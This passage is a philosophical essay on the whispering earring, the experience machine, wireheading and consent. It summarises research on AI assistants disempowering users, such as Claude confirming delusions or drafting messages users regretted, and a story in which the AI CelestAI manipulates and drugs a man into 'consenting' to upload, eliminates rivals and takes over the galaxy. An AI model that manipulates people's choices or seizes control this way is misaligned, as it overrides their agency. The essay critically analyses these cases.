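The wasted brains can support the conclusion that the earring preserves people, even though they seem to prove that it slowly kills them. A man with hardly any neocortex still runs his affairs and is loved by his family. What remains of his brain can't hold the knowledge this takes, so the earring must hold it. Functional continuity is the view that a person survives if the right pattern of memory, character and aims continues, whatever carries it. If that view is correct and the earring carries the pattern, the man has survived by moving into the earring.

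Derek Parfit gave this idea its best-known philosophical support in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit argued that we should care whether the replica's memories, intentions and character are continuous with yours, and not worry much about whether it is really you. He thought it made no difference what caused the continuity, so continuity produced by a piece of magic jewellery should be as good as continuity produced by a brain.

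A defender of the earring can add that we already delegate most of what we do. Nobody says "porridge" by consciously working out which muscles to move, and anyone who tried to catch a ball that way would drop it. Medication is a closer comparison. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may take stimulants and finally do what he had always meant to, and he approves of this even on days when he hasn't taken them. Few people would say he has betrayed his true self because he no longer struggles to open his post, and the earring might be a stronger drug of the same kind.

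Alexander answered a simple version of this defence on the day he posted the story. A commenter had asked why it mattered who lived such a life, as long as someone did. Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived a similar but better life. Most people would decline, but it's hard to tell how much of their refusal would come from a judgement about identity and how much from disgust at the worm.

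A more serious weakness of the comparison with a replica is that a replica would make the same decisions as the original, including the bad ones, while the earring makes better ones by some method of its own. It does not need to reproduce the wearer's thinking to do this, just as a chess program does not need to reproduce a grandmaster's thinking to improve on his moves. It needs knowledge about the wearer, specifically what would make him happy. A woman may be able to predict what her husband of forty years will order or say, but her mind does not contain his. Her model of him is crude, and a defender of the comparison could insist that a good enough model would have to include his experiences. Perhaps it would, but nothing in Alexander's story shows that the earring's model does.

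Stimulants also improve decisions, so improvement alone can't be what ends a person. But this gives the defence only limited support, because a man who takes stimulants still has to decide what to do with his afternoon, and he can skip a dose and compare. The wearer would need the neocortex to make that comparison, and the neocortex wastes away.

Alexander also never says that wearers keep their characters, and what little he does say slightly suggests that they don't. The 274 wearers presumably began with different tastes, yet they usually ended as rich pillars of the community with large families. If they had kept their characters, more of them would probably have chosen other kinds of lives, such as living alone.

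So the case for survival is weaker for the earring than for Parfit's machine, though survival can't be ruled out. The argument about deliberation doesn't depend on anyone dying, because a man could survive in every sense Parfit cared about and still have stopped making up his own mind.

### A jewel and a friend

Greg Egan's "Learning to Be Me" (1990) keeps the replacement of the brain but leaves out the advice. Everyone has a small computer in the skull, called the jewel, that receives the same sensations as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the two and corrects the jewel until it responds exactly as the brain does. At some point in adulthood, people have the brain removed and the jewel, which doesn't age, connected to the body. Because the jewel makes the same choices its owner would have made, including mistakes, the case for functional continuity is much stronger here than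 with the earring.

Shortly before his own operation, Egan's narrator finds that his body no longer does what he wants. He works out that he is the jewel, that the teacher has failed, and that he and the brain have begun to think different things. The man with the brain goes ahead with the operation, the narrator takes over his body, and nobody else notices. A watching family could not tell the difference, so we should be cautious about relying on the contented families of Alexander's wearers as evidence. The teacher's failure is a malfunction, though, so the story doesn't show that the jewel normally kills people.

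The friend in Stanisław Lem's "Automatthew's Friend" (1964) is, according to a reader's summary in the discussion on frontpage, an indestructible, selfless and perfectly rational assistant that sits in its owner's ear. When Automatthew's situation becomes hopeless, it recommends a quick and efficient suicide, purely out of concern for his state of mind. Like the earring, it has no purpose but its owner's good. Unlike the earring, it does not control its owner's muscles, so Automatthew remains a separate person who can find its advice appalling and argue against it.

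### Advice that changes the person advised

The earring gives people what they want, and researchers working on AI alignment often aim at something similar. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this aim is not enough. It usually treats people's intentions as fixed, but a powerful adviser soon influences them. The adviser can then succeed either by doing what people want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

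Mitelut and colleagues claim that systems built to satisfy human preferences will tend towards the second by design, rather than through error or hunger for power. They also find no mechanism in human biology or psychology that would reliably stop it. People can still feel strongly in control after something else has begun to cause their choices.

In Alexander's story, the breakfast turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted, "even though you didn't know it yourself". The earring may have discovered a preference she already had, or it may have served her bread every morning until she liked bread, and the two would feel the same to her.

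To show how the process might start, the researchers simulated people taking recommendations from truthful assistants that never coerced anyone. The assistants used temporal-difference learning, in which a program updates its estimate of how good an option is as new results come in. Chance biases in the recommendations could still grow. Suppose two cafés would each give you 0.6 units of enjoyment, but the assistant starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both. It picks the first at random, and you go. If the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, the first café is now at 0.51 and the second at 0.50, so it recommends the first again. The first estimate gradually rises towards 0.6, while the second stays at 0.50 because you never go there.

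Nobody has lied to you, and you have had a pleasant time. You could still walk to the other café, so this is at most a small loss of agency. The loss is larger if your habit has become a preference and you would now refuse to go. In the simulations where assistants could affect people's values as well as their choices, Mitelut and colleagues found that people's goals changed drastically even when the assistants had only a tenth or a hundredth of the influence of other factors. A simulation can show only that this is possible under its own assumptions, and real people get bored, have friends with other favourite cafés, and sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

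Mitelut and colleagues want designers to make preserving agency a goal in its own right, separate from satisfying people, even if that means satisfying them less. They expect and reject the reply that an assistant aligned with a person's intent would already respect her wish to keep choosing. They seem right that this wish is no safeguard if the assistant can change it. But they also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge how much agency people are losing, because people can't judge it well themselves. Oddly, the machine would then sometimes withhold what its users asked for in order to keep them free. Sledge's humanoids also acted as if they knew better than Aurora what was good for her, though they weren't trying to protect her freedom.

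### A million and a half conversations

No real adviser is always right, but millions of people now consult a machine about their private lives. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and academic colleagues, analyses about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did next, so the researchers looked mainly for the potential for each kind of distortion. They looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as expressed regret.

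| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a cautious figure for a popular chatbot, that would still be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

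Some of the patterns resemble what happens in Til Iosophrang. Users asked for romantic messages word for word, and Claude supplied them with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. One question from the users most dependent on Claude was "should I shower or eat first". Others relied on it to judge whether a partner was toxic. But the researchers generally didn't see the earring's steady progression from large decisions to small ones. Within a conversation, people who handed over their actions to Claude mostly kept doing so at about the same level. Since the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, they would have missed a progression that took months.

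In the same study, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were also above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on Claude's words and it had gone wrong. Some of them had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. So users expressed regret when a message went wrong with another person, but mostly didn't when the damage was to their own beliefs. That is another reason not to be reassured by the 274 wearers' lack of regret.

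The ratings matter because companies use such judgements in training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two answers people would favour, then reward the chatbot for answers that the model scores highly. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This is a milder result than the raw ratings suggested, but it also means the preference model did little to discourage the behaviour. The test didn't find the active pull towards loss of agency that Mitelut and colleagues predicted.

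The figures call for some caution. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so if all four were equally common, random guesses would fall that close 62.5% of the time. The results come from one company's users, and many people who regret following advice never go back to say so. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. New models came out at about that time, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed too, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

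The earring may not count as disempowering under their definition. They say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They care about whether people see the world accurately and act on their own values. The earring's wearers always do what makes them happiest, and nobody has told them anything false. The wearers would certainly show severe *potential* for distorted action, because they have handed over every decision, down to articulating the letter p. Whether their actions are actually distorted depends on whether a value judgement can be authentic when the person has stopped making any. The researchers think each person has to discover her own values, so they would probably say it can't, which is close to the fourth premise of the argument against the earring.

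A chatbot can also leave decisions to its user. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, an essay about the study, quotes a podcast interview with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. When a colleague has annoyed him, he sometimes has Claude ask him questions about how that person might be feeling. Then he tells the colleague what he and Claude came up with and asks whether it is right. Clark is not neutral about Claude, but his use of it differs from wearing the earring because Claude asks the questions and the colleague judges the answers. He says that the guess is sometimes wrong, and that this can be really helpful too, because the colleague sees that he has made the effort.

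## Machines that supply pleasure or a simulated life

Alexander's earring can make its wearers happy only through what happens in their lives, such as growing rich, marrying well or eating the right breakfast. A different machine might supply happiness directly, either as bare pleasure or as the experience of a simulated good life. People would need no skill, luck or company to be happy.

### A wire, a tank and a false world

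In Larry Niven's stories, "wireheads" send a small electric current down a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of through the activities that normally bring reward. A wirehead feels wonderful but doesn't believe that anything wonderful has happened. In "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a man starves to death with the current running. His death turns out to be murder, but other people in Niven's future buy the operation for themselves. Louis Wu, the hero of *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), is addicted to the wire but gives it up.

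The idea has a basis in experiments on rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy described rats that could press for food or current only during a short session each day, and some of them chose the current until they starved. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and argues that electrodes of this kind may mostly increase wanting, so the current may not have felt better than food. A wirehead might likewise be unable to stop even if he didn't enjoy the current very much.

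*The Experience Machine*, by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), describes an imaginary device that supplies a whole life. Its users float in a tank with electrodes on their brains and believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Unlike wireheads, they take pleasure in something, such as the novel or the friend, even though it doesn't exist.

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep most of humanity in pods and feed their brains a simulation of an ordinary late-twentieth-century city. Hardly anyone inside knows, and nobody chose it. The simulated life isn't especially pleasant. One of the machines' agents explains that they first tried a perfect world, but people's minds rejected it. TheCollector's *Nozick’s Experience Machine* compares Nozick's question with the choice offered to the hero, Neo, who can take a red pill and learn what lies outside or a blue pill and stay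 contentedly ignorant. Unlike the person in Nozick's question, Neo is already inside and doesn't know what the truth will be like.

In *The Matrix* (1999), Cypher knows that the machines' world is simulated. He has spent years outside it on a cold ship, eating slop and hiding from the machines. Over a simulated steak, he agrees to betray his captain if the machines put him back as somebody rich and important, with no memory of having left. He then murders several of his shipmates. The murders make it easy to condemn him without deciding whether his wish was foolish. Viewers would have had to consider that question if he had asked his friends to plug him back in and had hurt nobody.

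### The people outside the valley

Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's "The City of the Living Dead" was the cover story of *Science Wonder Stories* for May 1930, according to the issue's record at Comic Book Plus. It starts in Alvrosdale, a small farming valley apparently in northern Europe. Some two thousand years earlier, a geological catastrophe raised mountains all around the valley and cut it off. Its people have no machines and hate the thought of them, though they use gliders, which need no power. They vaguely know that the Machine reached an extraordinary perfection elsewhere and ran on what they call the Demon Power.

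Every year some of the young people fly out over the mountains. Before they leave, old Hal Hallstrom tells them what he found when he went. The Machine dominated the world outside, which at first seemed dead. Then he found living people joined to machinery that gave them electrical signals in place of their own senses. They were living through experiences that had nothing to do with their surroundings. Hallstrom tells his listeners that machines aren't evil in themselves but lead to evil results.

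Vintage Pop Fictions' *the city of living dead* (2016), an admiring review, calls the simulated life in this story fully developed virtual reality that replaces life instead of imitating it. The review also says that the story ignores individual characters, which weakens it as an argument. Hallstrom describes the city from the outside, as Odysseus describes the Lotus-eaters, and nobody inside says what it is like. He sees idle bodies, but the people may be enjoying themselves greatly. The title's "living dead" is fair if it means that they no longer do anything in the world, but the story needed to show, not assume, that they have no life worth having.

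Alvrosdale does not prove that people can resist such machines either. Butler's Erewhonians, who also lived behind mountains, had machines and fought a war to get rid of them. The people of Alvrosdale live as they do because of an earthquake, not by choice. Unlike Odysseus's sailors, the young people who fly out each year have heard the case against the machines before they meet one, but only from one old man.

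Manning apparently disliked even mild versions of what he had imagined. A grandchild's comment under the review recalls that he allowed each of his three children half an hour of radio a day. The children listened to one another's shares and so got an hour and a half, while he stamped up and down behind them muttering about "that hell box". If this family story is accurate, he chose rationing, which is not an option for his characters in the city.

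### A private world for everyone

According to Foreword Reviews, Deni Ellis Béchard's novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* (2025) opens with billions of people waking alone in rooms full of blue light. An artificial intelligence has decided that people are safe only in seclusion. It gives each of them a simulated world that changes to suit their wishes.

The United States has recently split in two after a second civil war. Ava, an artist, and Michael, a billionaire investor, live in the western half. They wake in separate realities and, according to Publishers Weekly's *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, only gradually realise that Michael's own project has done this to everyone in the world. His colleague Lux helped design it. Jae, a genetically engineered child with DNA from all three of them, has grown up in a white-supremacist society. Her lover, Simon, grew up poor and drifted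 into crime. Jae's child, Jonah, begins to doubt the machine's perfect world, although he grows up inside it and has known no other.

In a review that shares the title of Béchard's novel, *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, Zhou gives the machine's original instruction as "to never harm humans and to protect them". This is very close to the slogan of Williamson's humanoids, who had to confiscate Aurora's kitchen knives because she might cut herself. Béchard's machine can protect people while letting them do as they please, because nothing they do in its simulation can hurt anyone. Aurora could have all the knives she liked there, and Frank could have his football.

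For much of the book the characters relive their pasts and recover from them. The machine must then provide for people who have nothing left to mend and can have anything. Human desires keep changing, so a world that suited someone last year may not suit them now. The machine therefore shapes each world to its occupant's mind and satisfies desires for knowledge, sex, violence or making things in a way that keeps those desires steady. It also prolongs life indefinitely. In its "shared worlds" people seem to meet one another, but each is the only person there and meets only reflections.

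Nobody in the novel accepts an offer, so it isn't strictly a temptation story, but when Béchard described the scenario to a friend, the friend replied, "Where do I sign up?" His *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* recounts this exchange and traces the book to a question he had in 2019 about what a superintelligent AI might build if it followed human values too rigidly. During the Covid lockdown, he bought a virtual reality headset and used it to swim with sharks in his living room.

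### Nozick's offer and his reasons for refusing

Nozick thought most people would not give the friend's answer. In his 1974 version, firms have studied the lives of many other people and compiled a library of experiences. You choose two years of experiences and get into a tank, where you think it is all really happening. After two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Other people can plug in as well, so you needn't stay out to look after them, and Nozick asks the reader to ignore who would service the machines.

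This version has an exit, which later discussions often leave out. Over fifty years a user would come out about 25 times, for about four hours in total with the short breaks or ten days with the long ones. Nozick never discusses whether anybody would use a break to leave for good. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he retold the thought experiment with "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" as the suppliers, and made the choice last for the rest of the user's life. He also let the user programme in some uncertainty about what would happen.

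He gave three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob" who is neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

Nozick's first reason for refusing the machine, that we want to do things and not only experience them, is the most persuasive, though he wondered why we want this and didn't answer. Whether his second reason holds, that a person in the machine is an "indeterminate blob" with no character, depends on how the machine works. If it scripts everything in advance, the user only feels himself run into the burning house, and it would be odd to call him brave. But if it simulates the fire and leaves the decision to him, and he goes in believing the flames are real, that looks much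 like courage. Béchard's characters grieve, recover and have doubts in their simulated worlds, and Ava doesn't seem like a blob to the reader. The third reason, that the machine cuts us off from any deeper reality, will appeal most to people who think there is one. Nozick noticed that some users of psychoactive drugs defend them as a way to reach a deeper reality, while their critics regard the drugs as little experience machines.

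Nozick then imagined two more machines to address the experience machine's shortcomings. A transformation machine would turn you into the kind of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that you would have produced yourself. He still found them disturbing because they would be living our lives for us, which is also the usual complaint about the earring. He tentatively concluded that we want to do the living ourselves, in contact with reality.

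### The argument against hedonism

Nozick was arguing about what makes a life good, and did not mean his machine as a prediction. Hedonism, in the sense that matters here, holds that a life is good for the person living it only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. His argument against it can be set out like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside makes it good for the person living it.
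2. Life in the machine could feel better from the inside than any life outside.
3. So if hedonism is true, the machine offers the best life.
4. But most of us, on reflection, would not choose it for ourselves.
5. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters, and that we are right about this.
6. So hedonism is false.

A hedonist can accept the first premise and should accept the second, since Nozick is entitled to stipulate that his machine works. But people don't always accept a stipulation. Someone who imagines power cuts or bedsores may refuse the machine for reasons a hedonist would approve of.

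The fourth premise is a claim about people, and most of the philosophical dispute is over the fifth. A hedonist can reply that we learned to value truth because false beliefs usually end in pain, and that we go on valuing it out of habit in the one imaginary case where it no longer benefits us. Wanting something also doesn't make it good for us, an objection Nozick anticipated. In 1989 he said that we desire a connection with reality because it is important, rather than the other way round. His position is consistent, but the thought experiment can't establish it, since people would refuse the machine whether or not he is right.

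Nozick's other example is better in some respects because it doesn't involve a tank. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. In fact, critics snicker at his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our children, however pleasant it felt. A hedonist will suspect that we can't help imagining the day he learns the truth, though Nozick says it never comes. The hedonist may be right, but most people who try hard to leave that day out still feel sorry for the man.

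The example of an artist shows that pleasure may not be enough, and another puzzle challenges the idea that pleasures simply add up. Kraut (2024) pairs the experience machine with "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for an extremely long time. A splendid human life with 100 units of pleasure a year for 90 years contains 9,000 units. An oyster with one unit a year passes that total after 9,000 years. A hedonist who would happily enter Nozick's tank, with its novels and friendships, may still hesitate to swap places with the oyster. Wireheads seem to be somewhere between the two, and a machine that prolongs life indefinitely, as Béchard's does, could provide more pleasure in total while giving its occupants very little on any given day.

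### What people say they would choose

Nozick didn't survey anyone. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In his scenario, a stranger comes to your door and explains that someone plugged you in by mistake. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life. One group was told nothing more about that life. Another was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

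Dan Weijers (2014) first presented people with an offer similar to Nozick's original one, and 84% refused it. Many gave reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Weijers then wrote a scenario about a stranger who, without knowing it, has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, so that neither is more familiar. The stranger has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now settle in one or the other. Participants judged which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on others.

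Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) suspected that the tank and electrodes in Nozick's experience machine were putting people off, so they compared it with a pill that would supply pleasant experiences. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers in a large survey whether they would enter the machine.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
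| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| Bourget and Chalmers, philosophers | Enter the machine | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, really an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, really a prisoner | 87% |
| Weijers | Best for the stranger | 55% |

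Nozick was right that most people refuse his offer. But if they refused only because they value reality, most of De Brigard's students should have left the machine, at least for a life in Monaco. Yet half stayed. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current situation just because it is current. Nozick's readers believe they already live in reality, so they might refuse because they value it or because they are reluctant to change, and their answers don't show which.

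The difference between Hindriks and Douven's two figures is harder to interpret. People may find a pill less creepy than a tank. They may also imagine that someone who has taken a pill still gets up, goes to work and sees her friends, which would preserve much of the contact with reality that Nozick cared about.

### What status quo bias leaves standing

Because of status quo bias, most people's refusal to plug in is weaker evidence that most people think reality matters more than pleasure. The bias also casts doubt on one piece of Nozick's advice. He told readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had then used the theory that only experience counts to persuade themselves otherwise. A bias towards the familiar would probably affect that first impulse.

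These findings don't rescue hedonism. Just over half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to go back to them, giving up a tolerable life for an unknown one. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but a wish for pleasure alone isn't an obvious reason to take that risk. When the question was about a stranger whose happiest times had nearly all been in the machine, 45% recommended that he choose reality.

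More than inertia also seems to be involved. If people merely liked to stay where they were, more of them ought to leave reality for bliss than leave the machine for an unknown life. Instead, 84% would stay in reality and only 46% would stay in the machine. The comparison is rough, because different people answered different questions, and the fear of having electrodes put in affects only those still outside the machine.

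Not every preference for one's present life is a bias. A student who stays in the machine may be thinking of her mother and friends. They turn out to be simulated, but she has loved them for twenty years, and a villa in Monaco doesn't replace them. People outside the machine have similar attachments, and it would be strange to call a woman biased because she wouldn't exchange her husband for a slightly better one.

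The deceived artist example hardly depends on the status quo, because nobody in it has to switch lives. Anyone who thinks the artist's life has gone badly has a reason to doubt hedonism that De Brigard's experiment doesn't weaken. The prison result doesn't weaken Nozick's argument either. By 1989 he had said explicitly that he was asking whether the machine offered the best possible life, not whether it was better than a terrible alternative.

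### Knowing that one has left

De Brigard's students had to trust a man in sunglasses who might have been part of the programme, and the life he offered might have been another simulation. Stanisław Lem had worked through this problem ten years before Nozick's book, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long essay on where technology might lead.

Lem gave the name "phantomatics" to the creation of artificial realities that users can't tell from the real one. He stressed that signals must travel both ways between user and machine. A film plays the same way whatever the viewer does, but a phantomatic machine must detect when the user turns his head and change what he sees. Its user makes decisions and experiences the consequences, so Nozick's objection that people in his experience machine would choose nothing doesn't apply.

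A user who wants to stop may be unable to tell whether he has left the machine. Suppose he has asked for an afternoon of mountaineering. The attendant unhooks him, and he pays, goes home and has supper with his wife. All of this could still be part of the vision. If half of the machine's exits are false and he can't tell them from real ones, then at supper he is as likely to be in the machine as out of it. He can demand to leave again, but the machine could fake that exit too. He might ask his wife something that only she would know, but if the machine can read his memories, it can supply an answer that would convince him.

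The predicament of Lem's mountaineer resembles Descartes's worry that an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything. Most of us easily ignore the demon because we have no particular reason to believe in one, but the mountaineer knows that the machine exists and remembers getting into it. In Lem's later novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), drugs replace the machine, and the hero keeps discovering that the reality he has just reached is another hallucination.

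Nozick set aside the question of whether people can know they are outside the machine, treating it as separate from the question of value, but the two are connected. He thought a machine might be quite acceptable in limited doses, since it could teach people things or give them harmless pleasure. If people value actual contact with reality, a short visit to a perfect machine might not take that contact away, but it could take away their confidence that they have it. After such a visit, the mountaineer may really be at supper with his wife and still spend the evening wondering whether he is. Cypher, in *The Matrix*, avoids this doubt by asking to forget, but he could then never ask to be let out.

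### A person in incurable pain

Nozick's argument tries to show that experience isn't the only thing that matters. It doesn't support the broader moral that a sensible person should stay out of the machine, because other things can matter without always outweighing experience.

Suppose a forty-year-old woman has an untreatable nerve disease that will leave her in severe pain for most of every day for decades. She understands the machine and asks for it. Nozick's reasons for refusing it count for much less in her case than in a healthy reader's. She can do very little of what she wants to do. The pain has already worn away a good part of the person she was. She is mainly in contact with the pain, and it would be grotesque to tell her that it is at least real.

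A reader and the woman can value contact with reality equally and still have good reason to choose differently about the machine. In an invented example, that contact is worth 30 points and life in the machine feels like plus 50. A comfortable reader whose own life feels like plus 40 has 70 points outside, which is more than the machine offers, and should stay there. If the woman's life feels like minus 50, she has minus 20 outside and should go in.

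But the same numbers put the turning point at plus 20, a mildly pleasant life. Anyone below that would do better in the machine, including many people who are lonely, bored or badly paid. To keep them out, one would have to value reality at more than 30, or deny that the two kinds of value can be added up like this. Béchard thinks many people welcome AI because the dystopia they fear is the world they already live in, with its hunger, loneliness and early deaths. The obvious response is to improve the world, which is right for most of those people but would not help the woman with the nerve disease.

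She might not need a whole simulated life. If a device could stop only the pain, it would give her back the things Nozick cared about, and there would be no case for the tank. Without one, she could use the machine for twelve hours a day and see her children in the evening, which would also spare them some of the harm of her disappearance. Regular breaks would let her change her mind, but she would be poorly placed to judge her life as a whole either in or out of the tank. During each break she would be in agony and would almost certainly choose to go back, and inside the tank she wouldn't know there was anything to decide.

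A real patient had an experience a little like hers. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode deep in her brain to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and not washing. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the stimulator away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

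## Consent when the machine can change what people want

The patient with the electrode in her brain kept asking her relatives for opposite things. She was an adult and meant each request, so her family could not decide which to follow just by respecting her wishes.

In many temptation stories, someone consents. Aurora accepts a free trial, and the earring's wearers put it on and ignore its one warning. Their consent does much less to settle whether anyone has wronged them if the machine can change what they will want afterwards.

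### What makes a yes count

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent, because doctors need permission to operate on people. Roughly, a patient's consent is valid if she understands the relevant information, she can weigh it (a drunk or delirious patient may not be able to), nobody is pressuring her, and she has a real alternative.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish three ways of influencing someone's decision. Coercion uses a threat that the person can't resist, and persuasion uses reasons. Manipulation covers the wide range of influence in between, including leaving out information or catching someone at a low moment. Coercion always invalidates consent, but manipulation does so only when it is strong enough.

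A real alternative needn't be an attractive one. A woman with a burst appendix will probably die without an operation, and surgeons still accept her consent. We would judge her consent differently if the surgeon had made her ill in order to operate. So it matters how bad the alternative is, who made it bad, and why.

All these conditions concern the moment of choice. They rest on the assumption that a patient will want much the same things after her operation as she did when she signed the consent form.

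### Sour grapes and vampires

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have adjusted to what is available. Satisfying them is weak evidence that a person lives well. The fox's contentment is a poor reason to keep grapes from it.

Elster didn't think every change of taste was like this. People can learn from experience, and they can deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. He called this training "character planning" and contrasted it with adaptation that happens without the person noticing. He also thought a preference that had merely adapted would tend to reverse when the options changed back. If someone lowers the branch, the fox wants grapes again, whereas a person who has tried both town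 and country and prefers the town will probably still prefer it after moving away.

The philosopher L. A. Paul described a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, they love it, and they tell you that you can't understand until you try. You can't imagine what it would be like, and the bite has changed everyone who could tell you. Paul's everyday example is having a first child, which teaches parents something they couldn't have known beforehand and may change what they care about most. She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they choose in order to find out who they will become.

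People can validly consent to having a child or moving to another country without knowing what their new life will be like, so the information condition must require less than that. A reasonable version would require whoever makes the offer to disclose what they know, including that the person's wants will change and in which direction. Vampires could meet that requirement. But nobody designed a vampire's bite to make people approve of the change, whereas a machine could change people in exactly the way that gets their approval.

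### "Friendship Is Optimal"

Iceman published "Friendship Is Optimal" in November 2012. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the story begins in about 2011, when the toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios, run by Hanna, a leading expert on AI. An AI she wrote for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and she fears that somebody else will build a worse one. She puts the new game under the control of CelestAI, an AI that appears as the pony Princess Celestia and whose only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies".

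CelestAI invents a way to move a human mind permanently into the game's world, Equestria. The process destroys the body. She follows Hanna's rules to the letter. She can't coerce anyone into uploading, and she needs a person's spoken or written consent before she uploads them or changes something like their tastes. She also can't tell Hofvarpnir's employees anything she believes to be false.

Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an upload centre and becomes a pegasus. David is lonely and has had no luck with dating. CelestAI tells him that women chase "bad boys" and that people have lied to him about this all his life. Whether or not this is true, it persuades him. In Equestria he starts a romance with Butterscotch, a pony he had befriended in the game, whom CelestAI has now given a mind of her own. Everyone lives in a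 "shard", a world designed around its human occupant, and David's has about twenty mares to each stallion.

Outside, people with essential but unrewarding jobs leave, and society starts to collapse. CelestAI removes her rivals, including an AI about to release a plague that would have twisted everyone's face into a smile. She also deletes copies of Hanna's research and talks programmers who might build another AI into uploading. Within a few decades only one man is left, and he dies after she fails to persuade him to upload.

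She then turns the Earth and everything still living on it into computing material, followed by the rest of the galaxy and other galaxies. She destroys intelligent aliens along the way, because Hanna's instructions concern only humans. One six-limbed species fits her definition of a human, so she persuades its members to upload instead. After hundreds of millions of years, most people in Equestria show no sign of boredom, partly because they can ask her to remove it.

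### Lars has a beer

Lars, who works at Hofvarpnir, finds the ponies girly and supports the uploading business only for the money, which is losing its value because so many people have left. CelestAI manoeuvres him into coming to a centre to talk to her. He drinks one virtual beer there and gets drunk, apparently because she has put a large dose of real alcohol into his blood, and he agrees to upload.

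He is too drunk to have the capacity to consent, and any hospital would send him home until he was sober. The other conditions for consent still matter, because CelestAI could probably have persuaded him when he was sober.

CelestAI tells Lars no lies, but she chooses which truths to mention. For example, she doesn't mention that she could alter his brain so that he enjoyed being a pony, because at first he would have refused. *perils of optimizing in social contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who are steering you towards an outcome share information selectively, so you should assume their case is weaker than it sounds. This is good advice between people of similar ability, but it helps Lars less, because he doesn't know how much to discount what CelestAI says, and she can predict his discount and allow for it.

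Lars complains that she is effectively forcing him by arranging events until he agrees. She answers that this isn't coercion under the definition she has to follow. She is right, but that definition doesn't cover manipulation.

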